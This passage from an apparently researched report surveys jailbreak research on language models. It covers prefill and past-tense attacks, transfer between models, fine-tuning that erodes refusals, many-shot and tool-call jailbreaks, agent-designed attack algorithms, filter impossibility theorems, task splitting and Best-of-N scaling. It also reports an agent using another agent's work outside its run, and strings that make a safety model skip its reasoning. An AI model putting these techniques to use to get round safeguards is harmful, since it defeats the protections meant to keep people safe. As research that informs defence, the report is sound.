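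Later work has trained models to refuse even partway through a reply, without fully solving the problem. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that a 25-token prefill cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open-weight models. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted longer, but a 100-token prefill brought its refusal rate below 25%. Models given Qi and colleagues' recovery training refused about 40% of the time after 500 tokens. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such training only makes the failure happen later in the reply.

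They proposed checking the model's internal activity instead. At intervals, their system inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn, and a simple classifier reads the model's activity at that marker. This stopped nearly all harmful replies at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, with few false positives. The model's internal activity therefore contained the information needed to recognize a harmful reply, even while the model was writing one.

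Other teams have changed the training. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes refusal training in current models as shallow. Its method has the model write an assessment of the request before deciding whether to answer.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, also delay that decision, but the benefit seems modest. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) found that attacks succeeded on average 42.51% of the time against reasoning models and 45.53% against comparable models without reasoning. In *Strong but Brittle*, two attacks on gpt-oss succeeded more than 85% of the time at every level of reasoning effort. Li and colleagues found that reasoning helped more consistently against prefilling but sometimes made models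 more vulnerable to other attacks.

Results for commercial models vary by company. When Li and colleagues supplied the start of the model's reply, the success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 0.77% to 83.85% for Gemini 3 Flash. It rose only from 1.92% to 3.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed at 0.19% for GPT-5.2. The models' interfaces handle supplied text differently, so these figures do not measure the depth of refusal training alone.

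### Whether a repair covers close variants

A developer can train a model on reported attacks, but the model may learn only part of what the examples have in common. For example, in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used a language model to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, up to 20 times each. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests, but 57% after a single rewording and 88% after up to 20. With up to 20 rewordings, the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 0% to 53%. Questions about the future worked less well, on 61% of requests for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude.

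The same study compared the past-tense attack with an older one that adds optimized strings of text. Using the same judge, it found that each attack worked on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Against the newer GPT-4o, the old strings worked on 1% and the past tense on 65%. OpenAI had apparently fixed a known attack between the two models without fixing a much simpler one.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix this weakness in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained the model on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, pairing each version with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. To limit needless refusals, they added ordinary conversations to the training data in varying proportions.

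| Refusal examples in the training mix | Past-tense attack success rate | Refusals of harmless borderline requests |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair worked on requests outside the training set, so the model had learned more than the examples it was trained on. But the researchers did not report whether the repair also blocked future-tense questions, which had previously worked on a quarter of requests. The experiment is good evidence that the original refusal training was narrow, but it does not show that the repair was narrow too.

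A case in *Jailbroken* suggests that a repair can cover a whole technique and still leave others open. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. The model even refused a harmless question presented with the same role-play. Yet for each of the study's 32 harmful requests, at least one other attack succeeded. It is also plausible that repairs miss close variants of the same technique. FAR.AI's success with reworded public methods fits that explanation, but FAR.AI did not know which methods each company had tried to repair.

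The past-tense results for chat models are now out of date, and the closest recent retest used image generators. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports success rates of 83% for Google's Nano Banana Pro, 67% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 100% for the older SD-XL. The paper's averages across the three are lower, at 33.8% for a single rewording and 62.3% for an attack that strengthens the historical framing after each refusal. The technique can therefore work on a new kind of product, but these results don't show whether it still works on the text models of 2026.

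### Transfer between models

A published jailbreak is more useful to attackers if it also works on models other than the one it was made for. Xu and colleagues tested this for 13 attacks by creating prompts on four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and trying them on three open-weight models with between 3 billion and 27 billion parameters. Average success on those three ranged from 3.7% for an attack that uses ciphers to 43.4% for one that searches for prompts likely to make the model begin its answer affirmatively, with persuasion at 35.8%.

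Xu and colleagues also calculated a transfer ratio, γ = η / α, where α is the success rate on the original model and η the rate on the new one. Persuasion had a ratio of 0.90, so it worked almost as well on the new models. The cipher attack had a ratio of 0.14, perhaps because a cipher works only on a model that can read it. Three attacks had ratios above 1, so they succeeded more often on the new models. Xu and colleagues think this happens when the original model has stronger safeguards than the new one. The ratios are therefore better evidence of the risk to small open-weight models than of transfer to the best-defended ones.

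A jailbreak's success depends heavily on the target model. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models with a prompt that other researchers had optimized for GPT-4o. In English, the prompt worked for 15% of harmful requests on GPT-4o, 99% on the small Qwen2.5-7B and none on Claude Sonnet 4.

Researchers have established that jailbreaks transfer between models, but not why. Xu and colleagues suggest that models share tendencies from learning to predict text, such as continuing an answer once it has begun. Shared refusal training could also cause transfer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the past-tense attack had similar success rates on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and inferred that OpenAI had probably trained both in the same way. Neither study varied the training data or methods to see whether transfer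 changed, so both explanations remain conjectures.

Defenders can use transfer too. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends each prompt to several very small models before the main one. A jailbreak is likely to make some of the small models write something harmful, which a classifier can detect before the main model starts. On average, the system missed 32.4% fewer jailbreaks than a classifier given only the prompt, although the improvement varied widely.

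### Retraining, new languages and new kinds of input

Developers and their customers often train a model further after it has learned to refuse harmful requests, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new data is harmless. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize conversations, its rate of harmful replies in their test rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. The same training barely affected Google's Gemma model. Deliberately harmful data weakened Llama's refusals much faster, raising the rate to 87.9% after six training steps on 100 examples.

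Most of the damage was in the first few tokens, where refusal training had made its largest changes. When the researchers limited how much those tokens could shift, training on summaries raised Llama's rate to only 3.2%, and the model learned the task almost as well. This is strong evidence that shallow refusals are also fragile, at least in small open-weight models.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect in distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. DeepSeek had trained a version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on reasoning text from its R1 model. When Li and colleagues added misleading reasoning to the end of the prompt, the attack succeeded 58.6% of the time against this distilled model and 7.9% of the time against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which they treated as the original. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences between the two Llama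 versions.

Outsiders can see that a closed model's safety has declined, but usually not why. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) found that the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade users on extreme topics far more often than Google's policy would suggest, and that the June version did so much less. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) then found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request for persuasion in its tests, without a jailbreak, while GPT and Claude models had improved to near-zero compliance on extreme topics. Retraining may have undone Google's earlier safety work, but outsiders would see the same result if Google had changed its priorities or the system around the model.

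A weakness can reappear with new kinds of input even when the model keeps what it learned in earlier training. The prompt that never worked on Claude Sonnet 4 in English succeeded on 44% of requests in Turkish, 45% in Chinese and 47.5% in Swahili. Plain requests succeeded at most 6% of the time in any of the ten languages Atil and colleagues tested, so the model had learned to refuse in all of them, but its resistance to this jailbreak did not carry over from English. A shortage of text in a language can't be the whole explanation, because models have plenty of Chinese to learn from.

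The evidence on tools is weaker. Shida and colleagues inserted harmful tool calls into otherwise legitimate tasks for gpt-oss-20b and report a vulnerability rate of 98.8%, but do not say how many cases they tested. They suggest that once a model has treated a task as legitimate, it checks each later step less strictly.

### Defenses that developers choose not to use

Some known techniques keep working because blocking them has drawbacks for the developer. One is that the model refuses more harmless requests, and these refusals rose sharply in the past-tense repair above. Andriushchenko and Flammarion thought more training data could improve this trade-off, but a developer who wants few needless refusals may still accept some successful attacks.

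Running extra checks also takes time and computing power. A classifier that reads only the prompt needs little of either, but Cai and colleagues found that a widely used one caught only 71.6% of the prompts from one automated attack. A classifier that also reads the reply has more information, but the model must first spend time and computing power writing that reply.

Slower defenses don't always stop more attacks. Xu and colleagues compared five defenses on two small open-weight models. One, which reads the target model's internal activity before the model replies, added about three seconds. For most kinds of attack, it stopped all or nearly all attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Another, which rewrites replies, added about 30 seconds and usually stopped fewer. But the faster defense stopped less than half of the otherwise successful attempts when the attack unfolded over a conversation.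 The added delay can explain why a developer doesn't run every defense, but it is a weaker reason for running none.

Closing a weakness can also mean removing a feature. Several companies have let customers write the start of a model's reply because this gives customers more control over the output, but attackers can use the same feature to jailbreak the model. Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, tested this kind of attack on 11 models from four providers. The interfaces of three models rejected the supplied text, and every model that accepted it was at least partly vulnerable.

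Anthropic made a similar change with Claude Fable 5, its first model that does not let customers switch reasoning off. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that its researchers had told Anthropic that forcing reasoning on was the easiest way to stop their attack. They do not know whether this influenced the decision, but they expect Fable 5 to be mostly immune to the current version of the attack.

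Differences between developers are the best evidence that their choices matter. Li and colleagues found that three open-weight models from 2025 resisted attacks less well than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was more than a year older than any of them. They suggest that such gaps reflect how much each developer invests in safety. In mid-2026, FAR.AI's leaderboard showed similar differences in how much each company's interface blocked. But outsiders can't tell whether a defense is missing because of a deliberate decision, a lack of staff or a technical obstacle.

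Investing in safeguards does not make a model immune to jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about two years of testing with most of the leading companies, Davies reports that the team eventually broke the safeguards of every frontier model it tested. But the attacks had become much harder where companies had put dedicated engineering into those safeguards.

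## How new are new jailbreaks?

Most new jailbreaks seem to recombine techniques that were already public. The clearest exceptions are attacks that became practical only when models gained a new ability, such as reading very long prompts or calling other programs. Combinations of known techniques can still be effective. A 2026 attack by He and Li that combined known ideas worked on more than a third of harmful requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, while four older attacks each worked on less than 4%.

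### Recurring skills in published attacks

In 2025, Mahavir Dabas and colleagues named this idea in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*. They proposed breaking jailbreaks into a dictionary of recurring skills, which developers could use to prepare models for unseen attacks. A skill is a small tactic, and a single prompt often combines several. Examples include demanding a fixed output format, attributing a claim to somebody else, and showing the model examples of an assistant complying.

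*Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (Kang, Dabas et al., 2026) collects 1,494 prompts from 32 attacks published between November 2022 and November 2024. The titles and dates alone show some repetition. A paper on hiding requests in ciphers appeared in August 2023, one on personalized encryption in February 2024, and one on flipping the order of characters in October 2024. Two papers on jailbreaking models in other languages came out a week apart. By August 2024, researchers had published a formal language for composing jailbreaks from parts.

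The team then tested whether a model processes these attacks differently. They ran the prompts through Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open-weight model with weak refusal training, and recorded its internal activity at the end of each prompt. On a two-dimensional plot of that activity, prompts from different attacks often lay close together, so attacks with very different wording may affect the model in similar ways. The plot is weak evidence on its own, because reducing the data to two dimensions can place unrelated prompts close together. Even 25 dimensions kept only 73% of the variation.

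A training experiment gave more direct evidence. Kang and colleagues trained the model to refuse between 50 and 100 of the prompts, which they chose either at random or to cover as wide a range of internal activity as possible. They then tested the trained model on WildJailbreak, an existing set of 2,000 prompts, and on another 2,000 that Dabas and colleagues had built from two to five skills each. The table shows how many prompts the model explicitly refused.

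| Jailbreak prompts in training | Skill-built set, varied choice | Skill-built set, random choice | WildJailbreak, varied choice | WildJailbreak, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 174 | 169 | 141 | 125 |
| 80 | 690 | 660 | 437 | 402 |
| 100 | 940 | 905 | 498 | 461 |

After training on 100 varied examples, the model refused 47% of the skill-built prompts and 25% of the WildJailbreak prompts. Training on a few published attacks therefore carried over to many other prompts, as one would expect if jailbreaks share parts. But choosing varied examples added at most 37 refusals out of 2,000, so knowing which attacks overlapped inside the model helped only a little. The training prompts also came from the whole two-year period, so the experiment can't show whether training on attacks from 2023 would have prepared a model for those of 2024.

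Professional attackers also seem to reuse old ideas, though academic papers might repeat one another more, since researchers are expected to build on earlier work. Most of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* came from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards. Some had submitted their jailbreaks to Anthropic's bug bounty program, which takes reports from outsiders, and others worked with the British and American government AI institutes. Nineteen of the 28 use ciphers, and the rest use techniques such as role-play and optimized strings of text. Some combine several mechanisms. The researchers picked the 28 for breadth, so they are not a random sample of what attackers do.

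FAR.AI's leaderboard study suggests that part of an attacker's skill is knowing which techniques to reuse. Its expert relied on a small set of techniques that each raised the success rate, while many techniques in the random combinations had no effect or made the attack worse. Timm and colleagues also used at most one text or image disguise per prompt, because chains of disguises tend to produce prompts that the model can't read, which makes many possible combinations useless.

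### Attacks designed by AI agents

*Claudini* (2026) tested whether AI agents could invent better attack algorithms. The agents worked on attacks that search for a short string of text to add to a prompt. This kind of search needs access to the model's weights, so an attacker can run it directly only on open-weight models. Let x be the added string and t₁, t₂, …, t_T the tokens that the attacker wants the model to write. The search tries to minimize the loss:

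L(x) = −Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | prompt with x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

A lower loss means the model is more likely to write the target text, and a loss of zero would mean it was certain to. The agents wrote the program that searches for the string, ran the program, read the results and tried again, about 100 times in each run. At the start, the researchers gave them 33 published methods and their scores. Most experiments used Claude Opus 4.6.

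The agents beat every published method. One target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that judges whether messages are safe. On 40 unseen requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the agents' best designs from two separate runs succeeded 75% and 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best published method. Another design succeeded 100% of the time in a prompt injection test against a model trained to resist such attacks. The best published method, after automated tuning, succeeded 82% of the time.

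Most of this progress came from recombination. The best design in the first run took its way of smoothing the search from one published method and its way of scoring candidates from another. The best design in the second run combined a published method with iterated local search, in which the program changes a few tokens when the search gets stuck, searches briefly from there, and keeps the result if it is better. *Claudini* counts such ways of escaping when the search is stuck as the main source of new ideas, but its reference for this one is a 2003 handbook chapter on optimization, so the idea was new to the agents' jailbreak designs but not to computer science. Most of the other versions changed only numerical settings.

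The researchers also withheld the library and gave the agents only one earlier method, a well-known algorithm from 2023. The task was to make a small model write random tokens. Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did worse without the full library. Opus 4.6's loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and GPT-5.5's rose from 1.06 to 6.03.

The gap probably understates how much the agents depended on earlier work, because they still had internet access. Opus 4.6 found another published method online and downloaded a second model to use with it. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the settings of the method it had. It also found the solutions of a Claude agent running on the same computers and started building on them, so the researchers restarted the run from an earlier point.

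AI agents may be able to do more than recombine existing ideas. The paper treats its results as a lower bound on what agents can do, because the researchers asked them to improve on a library, which encourages reuse, and because each step was a complete attack run, which left little room to explore half-formed ideas. The two best agents, Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, arrived at the same idea independently, so both may have settled on a good solution that was easy to reach. Newer models may also be more inventive.

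### Jailbreak research as material for attacks

He and Li's attack disguises a harmful request partly by surrounding it with discussion of AI safety research, so that the request looks like part of a legitimate study. They describe the attack as a heavily customized combination of several earlier ideas, including long harmless-looking contexts and tool calls.

The original version of the attack discussed a paper about jailbreaks and worked on 72% to 86% of requests. It worked about as often with papers on how developers train models to behave well, succeeding on 66% to 84% of requests depending on the model and the paper. With a paper about a database system, the rate fell to between 54% and 64%. The context therefore helps most when it is related to AI alignment, but it need not describe any attack.

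So withholding jailbreak papers would not have prevented this attack. But publishing a new attack can still help others use it, even without the exact prompts. He and Li gave a coding agent a short written specification, and it built a working version in each of five runs for about $3 a run. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never refused. According to one of the two judges, these versions succeeded 72% to 75% of the time on average, depending on the target. *Jailbreak Foundry* uses agents to rebuild attacks from published papers, which also makes leaving out the prompts less useful.

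Defenders also benefit when published attacks are easy to rebuild. According to *Jailbreak Foundry*, researchers often have to add new attacks to test suites by hand, so the suites are hard to keep up to date. An agent that can turn a paper into a test soon after publication would shorten the delay. Publication also informs developers whom the researchers did not contact privately. Whether these benefits outweigh the help to attackers probably depends on how quickly developers act on what they read.

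After reporting the attack to developers, He and Li tried it on GPT-5.6 Sol. Their stronger version succeeded on 36–41% of requests, depending on the test and judge, compared with 73–86% on the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The follow-up doesn't show how much of the drop came from their report and how much from general improvements to the model.

FAR.AI combined mostly public techniques and found no universal jailbreak of the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with He and Li's result, because they used a broader mix of requests, including ones about harassment and copyright, and their success rate would not have met FAR.AI's 75% threshold. But FAR.AI's result does not mean that the model resists every attack built from known techniques.

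### Attacks that needed a new ability

Some attacks were impossible or pointless against earlier models. Many-shot jailbreaking, which Cem Anil and colleagues described in 2024, fills a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, so that the model continues the pattern. In He and Li's tests, a version with 256 exchanges averaged about 32,000 to 157,000 tokens per attack, depending on the model and test. It succeeded on 64% to 71% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 but on none of those to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

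The older Vicuna-13B can read only about 4,000 tokens at once, so He and Li cut the attack to 16 exchanges. This often worked because Vicuna's safeguards were weak. Developers of such models had no reason to defend against the full-length attack, which would not fit. But the idea dates back to at least October 2023, when one of the papers in Kang and colleagues' collection described jailbreaking with a few examples. Defenses have since adapted, and OpenAI's filters blocked the 256-exchange prompts before they reached GPT-5.6 Sol.

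Tool calling is the strongest evidence that a new ability can create a new weakness. A model that works as an agent can call another program by filling in structured fields. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the stronger version of He and Li's attack succeeded on 2% of requests in ordinary conversation and on 72% to 84% when the model answered through a tool call. In a comparison that kept the earlier part of the attack fixed, three models refused 78% of the time in conversation and 9% in tool calls.

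He and Li's proposed explanation is that developers mainly use ordinary conversations to teach models to refuse, and agent tasks to teach safe tool use. Neither kind of training would then cover a harmful question that is unrelated to any agent task but asks for its answer as a tool call. This explanation fits the results, but He and Li did not examine the companies' training data. The effect also varies by model, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was slightly more vulnerable in conversation. Tool-call jailbreaks were already public by then, and He and Li credit earlier researchers with the idea.

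Images create a similar gap. The developer of a text-only model doesn't need to defend against harmful requests written inside images. Once the model accepts images, a filter that reads only typed text will miss those requests. Timm and colleagues included this disguise in their tests and recommend that filters also check text extracted from images. They don't name the techniques they ranked in their public report, so it's unclear how much images contributed to the jailbreaks they found. Researchers had already published a similar text-only disguise in February 2024, a jailbreak that draws words using keyboard characters.

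Attackers can also manipulate the reasoning that some models write before they answer. The agents in *Claudini* searched for strings that would make gpt-oss-safeguard-20b skip its reasoning and immediately give a verdict of "safe". Li, Zhen and colleagues instead added misleading reasoning to prompts. Earlier models had no separate reasoning stage for developers to protect. But the attack on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b still uses the old method of forcing a model to begin its output in a particular way.

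### What a defender could have anticipated

Much of this was predictable in general terms. Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalization, published in 2023, implied that each new kind of input could open a gap in refusal training. A developer who reran every known technique whenever a model gained a new kind of input or output, such as images or tool calls, would probably find some of these gaps before release. Developers can also expect attackers to try new ciphers, personas and languages, and to combine them.

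Public knowledge is less useful for predicting which combination will work. Timm and colleagues found that some techniques helped in every domain and on both vulnerable models, while others helped only in some cases. There are far too many combinations to test, and a developer can't test an ability that no model has yet.

How many jailbreaks count as new depends on how finely one divides techniques. Most later attacks would probably fit one of Xu and colleagues' seven families, but a new attack is more likely to contain something missing from FAR.AI's list of 67 parts. Many-shot jailbreaking could count as a new technique or as a longer version of an old one. Kang and colleagues write that skill lists written by people can't be complete and often contain overlapping entries, which researchers then have to merge. How researchers merge them affects how many skills there seem to be and whether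 the list seems to have stopped growing.

For a developer, how new a jailbreak is matters less than whether defenses against earlier attacks stop it. Those defenses often fail even when the new attack uses only known techniques, as Shida and colleagues found when they combined several against gpt-oss-20b.

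## Is the attack surface really unbounded?

Attackers will probably never run out of jailbreaks for a useful language model, but finding them could become harder. People who call the attack surface unbounded usually point to the huge number of possible prompts, to mathematical proofs that safeguards can fail, or to experiments in which enough attempts nearly always succeed. The number of prompts proves little. The proofs concern a model or a filter on its own, while a deployed system has other defenses. The experiments are more persuasive, though most used models that are now old or small.

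### The number of possible prompts

If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and each position in a prompt can hold any of them, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, different prompts of 100 tokens. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly 10⁸⁰. The vast majority of these prompts are gibberish, but no developer will ever test all the rest.

But a simple rule can cover inputs that nobody has tested. There are infinitely many whole numbers, and you can tell whether any one of them is even from its last digit. The publisher of the detective-novel chatbot could add a filter that blocks every reply containing the murderer's name. This filter works the same way for all 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts, including the butler's scene and the inspector's diary, because it checks only the reply.

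The publisher's main difficulty is that a reply can reveal the murderer without containing the name. It could spell the name backwards, or mention the only character with a limp. To catch those replies, the filter would have to judge what a text means, and nobody knows how to write an exact rule for that.

The number of possible prompts limits what testing can prove. Timm and colleagues tested a random sample from more than 100 million combinations and found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If the sample was representative, their upper limit of 0.3% still allows for about 300,000 universal jailbreaks among those combinations. Further testing would lower this limit, but testing only a sample can't bring it to zero.

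### A theorem about models

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that a long enough prompt can bring out a behavior that training has made rare but not removed. The proof treats a model P as a mixture of two sources of text, an ill-behaved one (P₋) and a well-behaved one (P₊):

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before any prompt. Training that discourages bad behavior makes α small. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one kind of behavior, such as politeness.

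The theorem needs three assumptions. The weight α must be above zero. The average score of text from P₋ must be no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. And the two sources must stay distinguishable: in text drawn from P₋, the logarithm of the ratio between each new sentence's probability under P₋ and under P₊ must average more than a fixed number β. Then for any ε above zero, however small, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences this takes is at most

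(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The prompt changes the odds between the two sources. A language model predicts each sentence from the text before it, so text typical of P₋ makes the model continue more like P₋. Each sentence drawn from P₋ typically multiplies the odds in favor of P₋ by at least e^β, so the odds grow exponentially and a few sentences can make up for a very small α.

Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities for Meta's Llama models, putting log(1/α) between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. If log(1/α) is 20, the ill-behaved source has a starting weight of about two in a billion. With β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula then gives (20 + 2.3 + 1.4) / 10, or about 2.4, so three sentences are enough. If more training made α a thousand times smaller, the result would rise only to about 3.1, or four sentences.

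The team also tried the method on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used its text as prompts. The original model stopped behaving well after about three sentences, close to the theory's estimate. Putting instructions to behave well before the prompt delayed this by about one sentence. In these tests, β was about five times as high for the chat model as for the version without safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that this training may make bad behavior rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

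Other theorems in the paper cover three common defenses, and in each case the attacker needs a longer prompt but can still succeed. If the developer adds a system prompt, the bound grows in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the attacker must also outweigh the model's own refusals, which make further good behavior more likely. If the system writes n replies and returns the best one, the bound grows by only (log n)/β. With β = 10, choosing among 1,000 replies adds about 0.7 sentences.

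The theorem assumes that a model contains a whole source of text that behaves badly in every context and remains distinguishable from the rest. This is much stronger than assuming that bad behavior has some probability, since a language model gives almost every string of words a tiny probability. People often summarize the theorem as "any behavior with some probability can be drawn out", which leaves out most of the assumptions. Wolf and colleagues found some support for them in Llama models but left it to future work to establish whether real models divide this way. Nguyen and colleagues, who got harmful answers from Llama 2 by repeating plain requests, also interpret their results as a sign that training suppresses unsafe behavior without excluding it. Their results support the assumption that α is above zero, at least for older open-weight models, but not the assumption that the sources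 are distinguishable.

The theorem also guarantees little of practical use to an attacker, because it concerns the average score of the model's next sentence. A model can write a disagreeable sentence without being able to produce the many correct steps that a working exploit requires.

For a deployed system, the theorem's biggest gap is that it does not cover safeguards that can withhold a reply. In the version with n replies, the system must return one of them even if all are bad, but a classifier can block them all. An input classifier might also easily catch the prompts in the proof, since their text is much more typical of bad behavior than of good. An attacker could look for subtler prompts, but the theorem does not guarantee that any exist. Wolf and colleagues mention limiting prompt length as a possible defense, but by their estimates the limit would have to be a few sentences, which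 would make the model nearly useless.

Account bans don't affect the theorem, because it establishes only that a prompt exists. They affect the search for that prompt.

### Why filters cannot judge every text

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar case against filters outside the model. It starts from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. The theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a certain property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some programs behave maliciously and some don't, so no filter can correctly sort every program into malware and harmless software.

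The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this but note that people who write virus detectors struggle with the same problem in practice. More importantly, Rice's theorem rules out only a filter that makes no mistakes in either direction. A filter that blocks all code lets no malware through, though it also blocks harmless code. Anthropic's safety margin is a milder form of this approach.

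Glukhov and colleagues' second result concerns coded replies and holds for texts of limited length. Suppose a visitor to the detective chatbot sets up a code in which weekdays stand for the suspects, and the chatbot replies "Tuesday". A filter that checks only this reply cannot determine whether it reveals the murderer.

The proof generalizes this example. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that the filter must block the coded version of a forbidden text if the user can decode it. For any forbidden text and any permitted one, some code turns the first into the second. The filter has no information about which code the user has in mind, so it would have to block the permitted text too. This holds for every permitted text, so a filter that blocks any text must block every text.

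The proof works because the filter reads only the reply. A filter that also reads the prompt would see the visitor set up the code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover such filters, but they argue that a user can describe the code in a program so complicated that the filter would have to run it to determine what it does. They did not consider filters that examine the model's internal activity, as the probe in Fable 5.1 does.

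In 2025, Sarah Ball, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that input filters have a limit too. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are some language models for which an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. A filter usually has less computing power than the model it protects, so an attacker can hide a request in a puzzle that only the model has time to solve. A filter as powerful as the model might solve the puzzle as well, but running it on every request would take a lot of computing power.

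These results match a real weakness, since many jailbreaks use ciphers. But developers can stop many codes without a perfect filter. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the red-team study discussed earlier, tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with fixed disguises such as standard encodings and simple ciphers. Of 46,956 attempts on each model, only 80 worked against Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Fable 5 (0.04%). But these disguises were well known, and a code that an attacker has just invented is a harder test.

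### Splitting a forbidden task

Glukhov and colleagues' broadest argument involves no disguise. They write a forbidden text w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where the pieces e₁ to eₙ are each permitted and S is the structure that combines them. In one of their examples, the forbidden text is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of its functions also appear in ordinary programs, and a user can request each in a separate conversation. A filter that examines one conversation at a time never sees S.

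In the most extreme version, the filter allows the model only two replies. The user lets one stand for 0 and the other for 1, then asks for the forbidden text one binary digit at a time. So in principle, any output filter that permits at least two replies can leak any text the model can write, provided the user's instructions reach the model.

Usage limits matter a great deal here. At eight binary digits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 requests. A developer who monitors accounts could notice that many strange requests, or cap the number allowed. A less extreme split might take only a handful of ordinary-looking requests, which are much harder to notice.

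To split a task, the user must also know enough about S to choose the pieces and assemble them. For example, a user who can get any letter of the alphabet from a model still needs to know the forbidden text to put the letters in the right order. Trajectory Labs' testers succeeded against Fable 5.1 only with a second model's help. The technique is therefore most useful to people who already have some expertise, or another source of it.

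Glukhov and colleagues argued that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem, and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring alongside filters. The splitting argument still holds with these measures in place, because an attacker can spread the pieces over several accounts, or over several companies' models, so that no single developer sees them all. But each new account takes effort, and the attacker has to keep every part of the project looking innocent.

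### Success after many attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on repeated attempts. A program randomly changed the spelling and capitalization of a harmful request and sent the altered versions to a model until it got a harmful answer or reached N attempts. The program didn't use the results of failed attempts to choose later ones. The team tested 159 harmful requests, checked apparent successes by hand, and counted an answer as a success even if it gave only part of the information.

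With 10,000 attempts per request, the method succeeded on 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and at least 50% for every text model tested. A single plain request to Claude had worked 0.6% of the time. Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = a N^(−b)

The left side is zero when every request succeeds and grows as the success rate falls. The constant a sets the starting difficulty, and b sets how quickly the success rate rises with more attempts.

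The two published rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are enough to work out both constants. The model gave harmful answers to 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. The negative log of the rate therefore fell from about 0.89 to about 0.25, a factor of about 3.6, while N grew by a factor of 100. This gives b = log(3.6) / log(100), or about 0.28, and a is then about 3.2. With these constants, the formula can estimate the rate for other numbers of attempts.

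| Attempts per request | Success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 62% | Calculated from the formula |
| 10,000 | 78% | Measured |
| 100,000 | 88% | Calculated from the formula |
| 1,000,000 | 93% | Calculated from the formula |

Success keeps rising, but each further gain takes many more attempts. Under this power law, reaching 99% would take about a billion attempts per request. Hughes and colleagues tested the power law by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and comparing its predictions with the final results, at up to 10,000 attempts. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, but nobody has confirmed the power law at a billion attempts.

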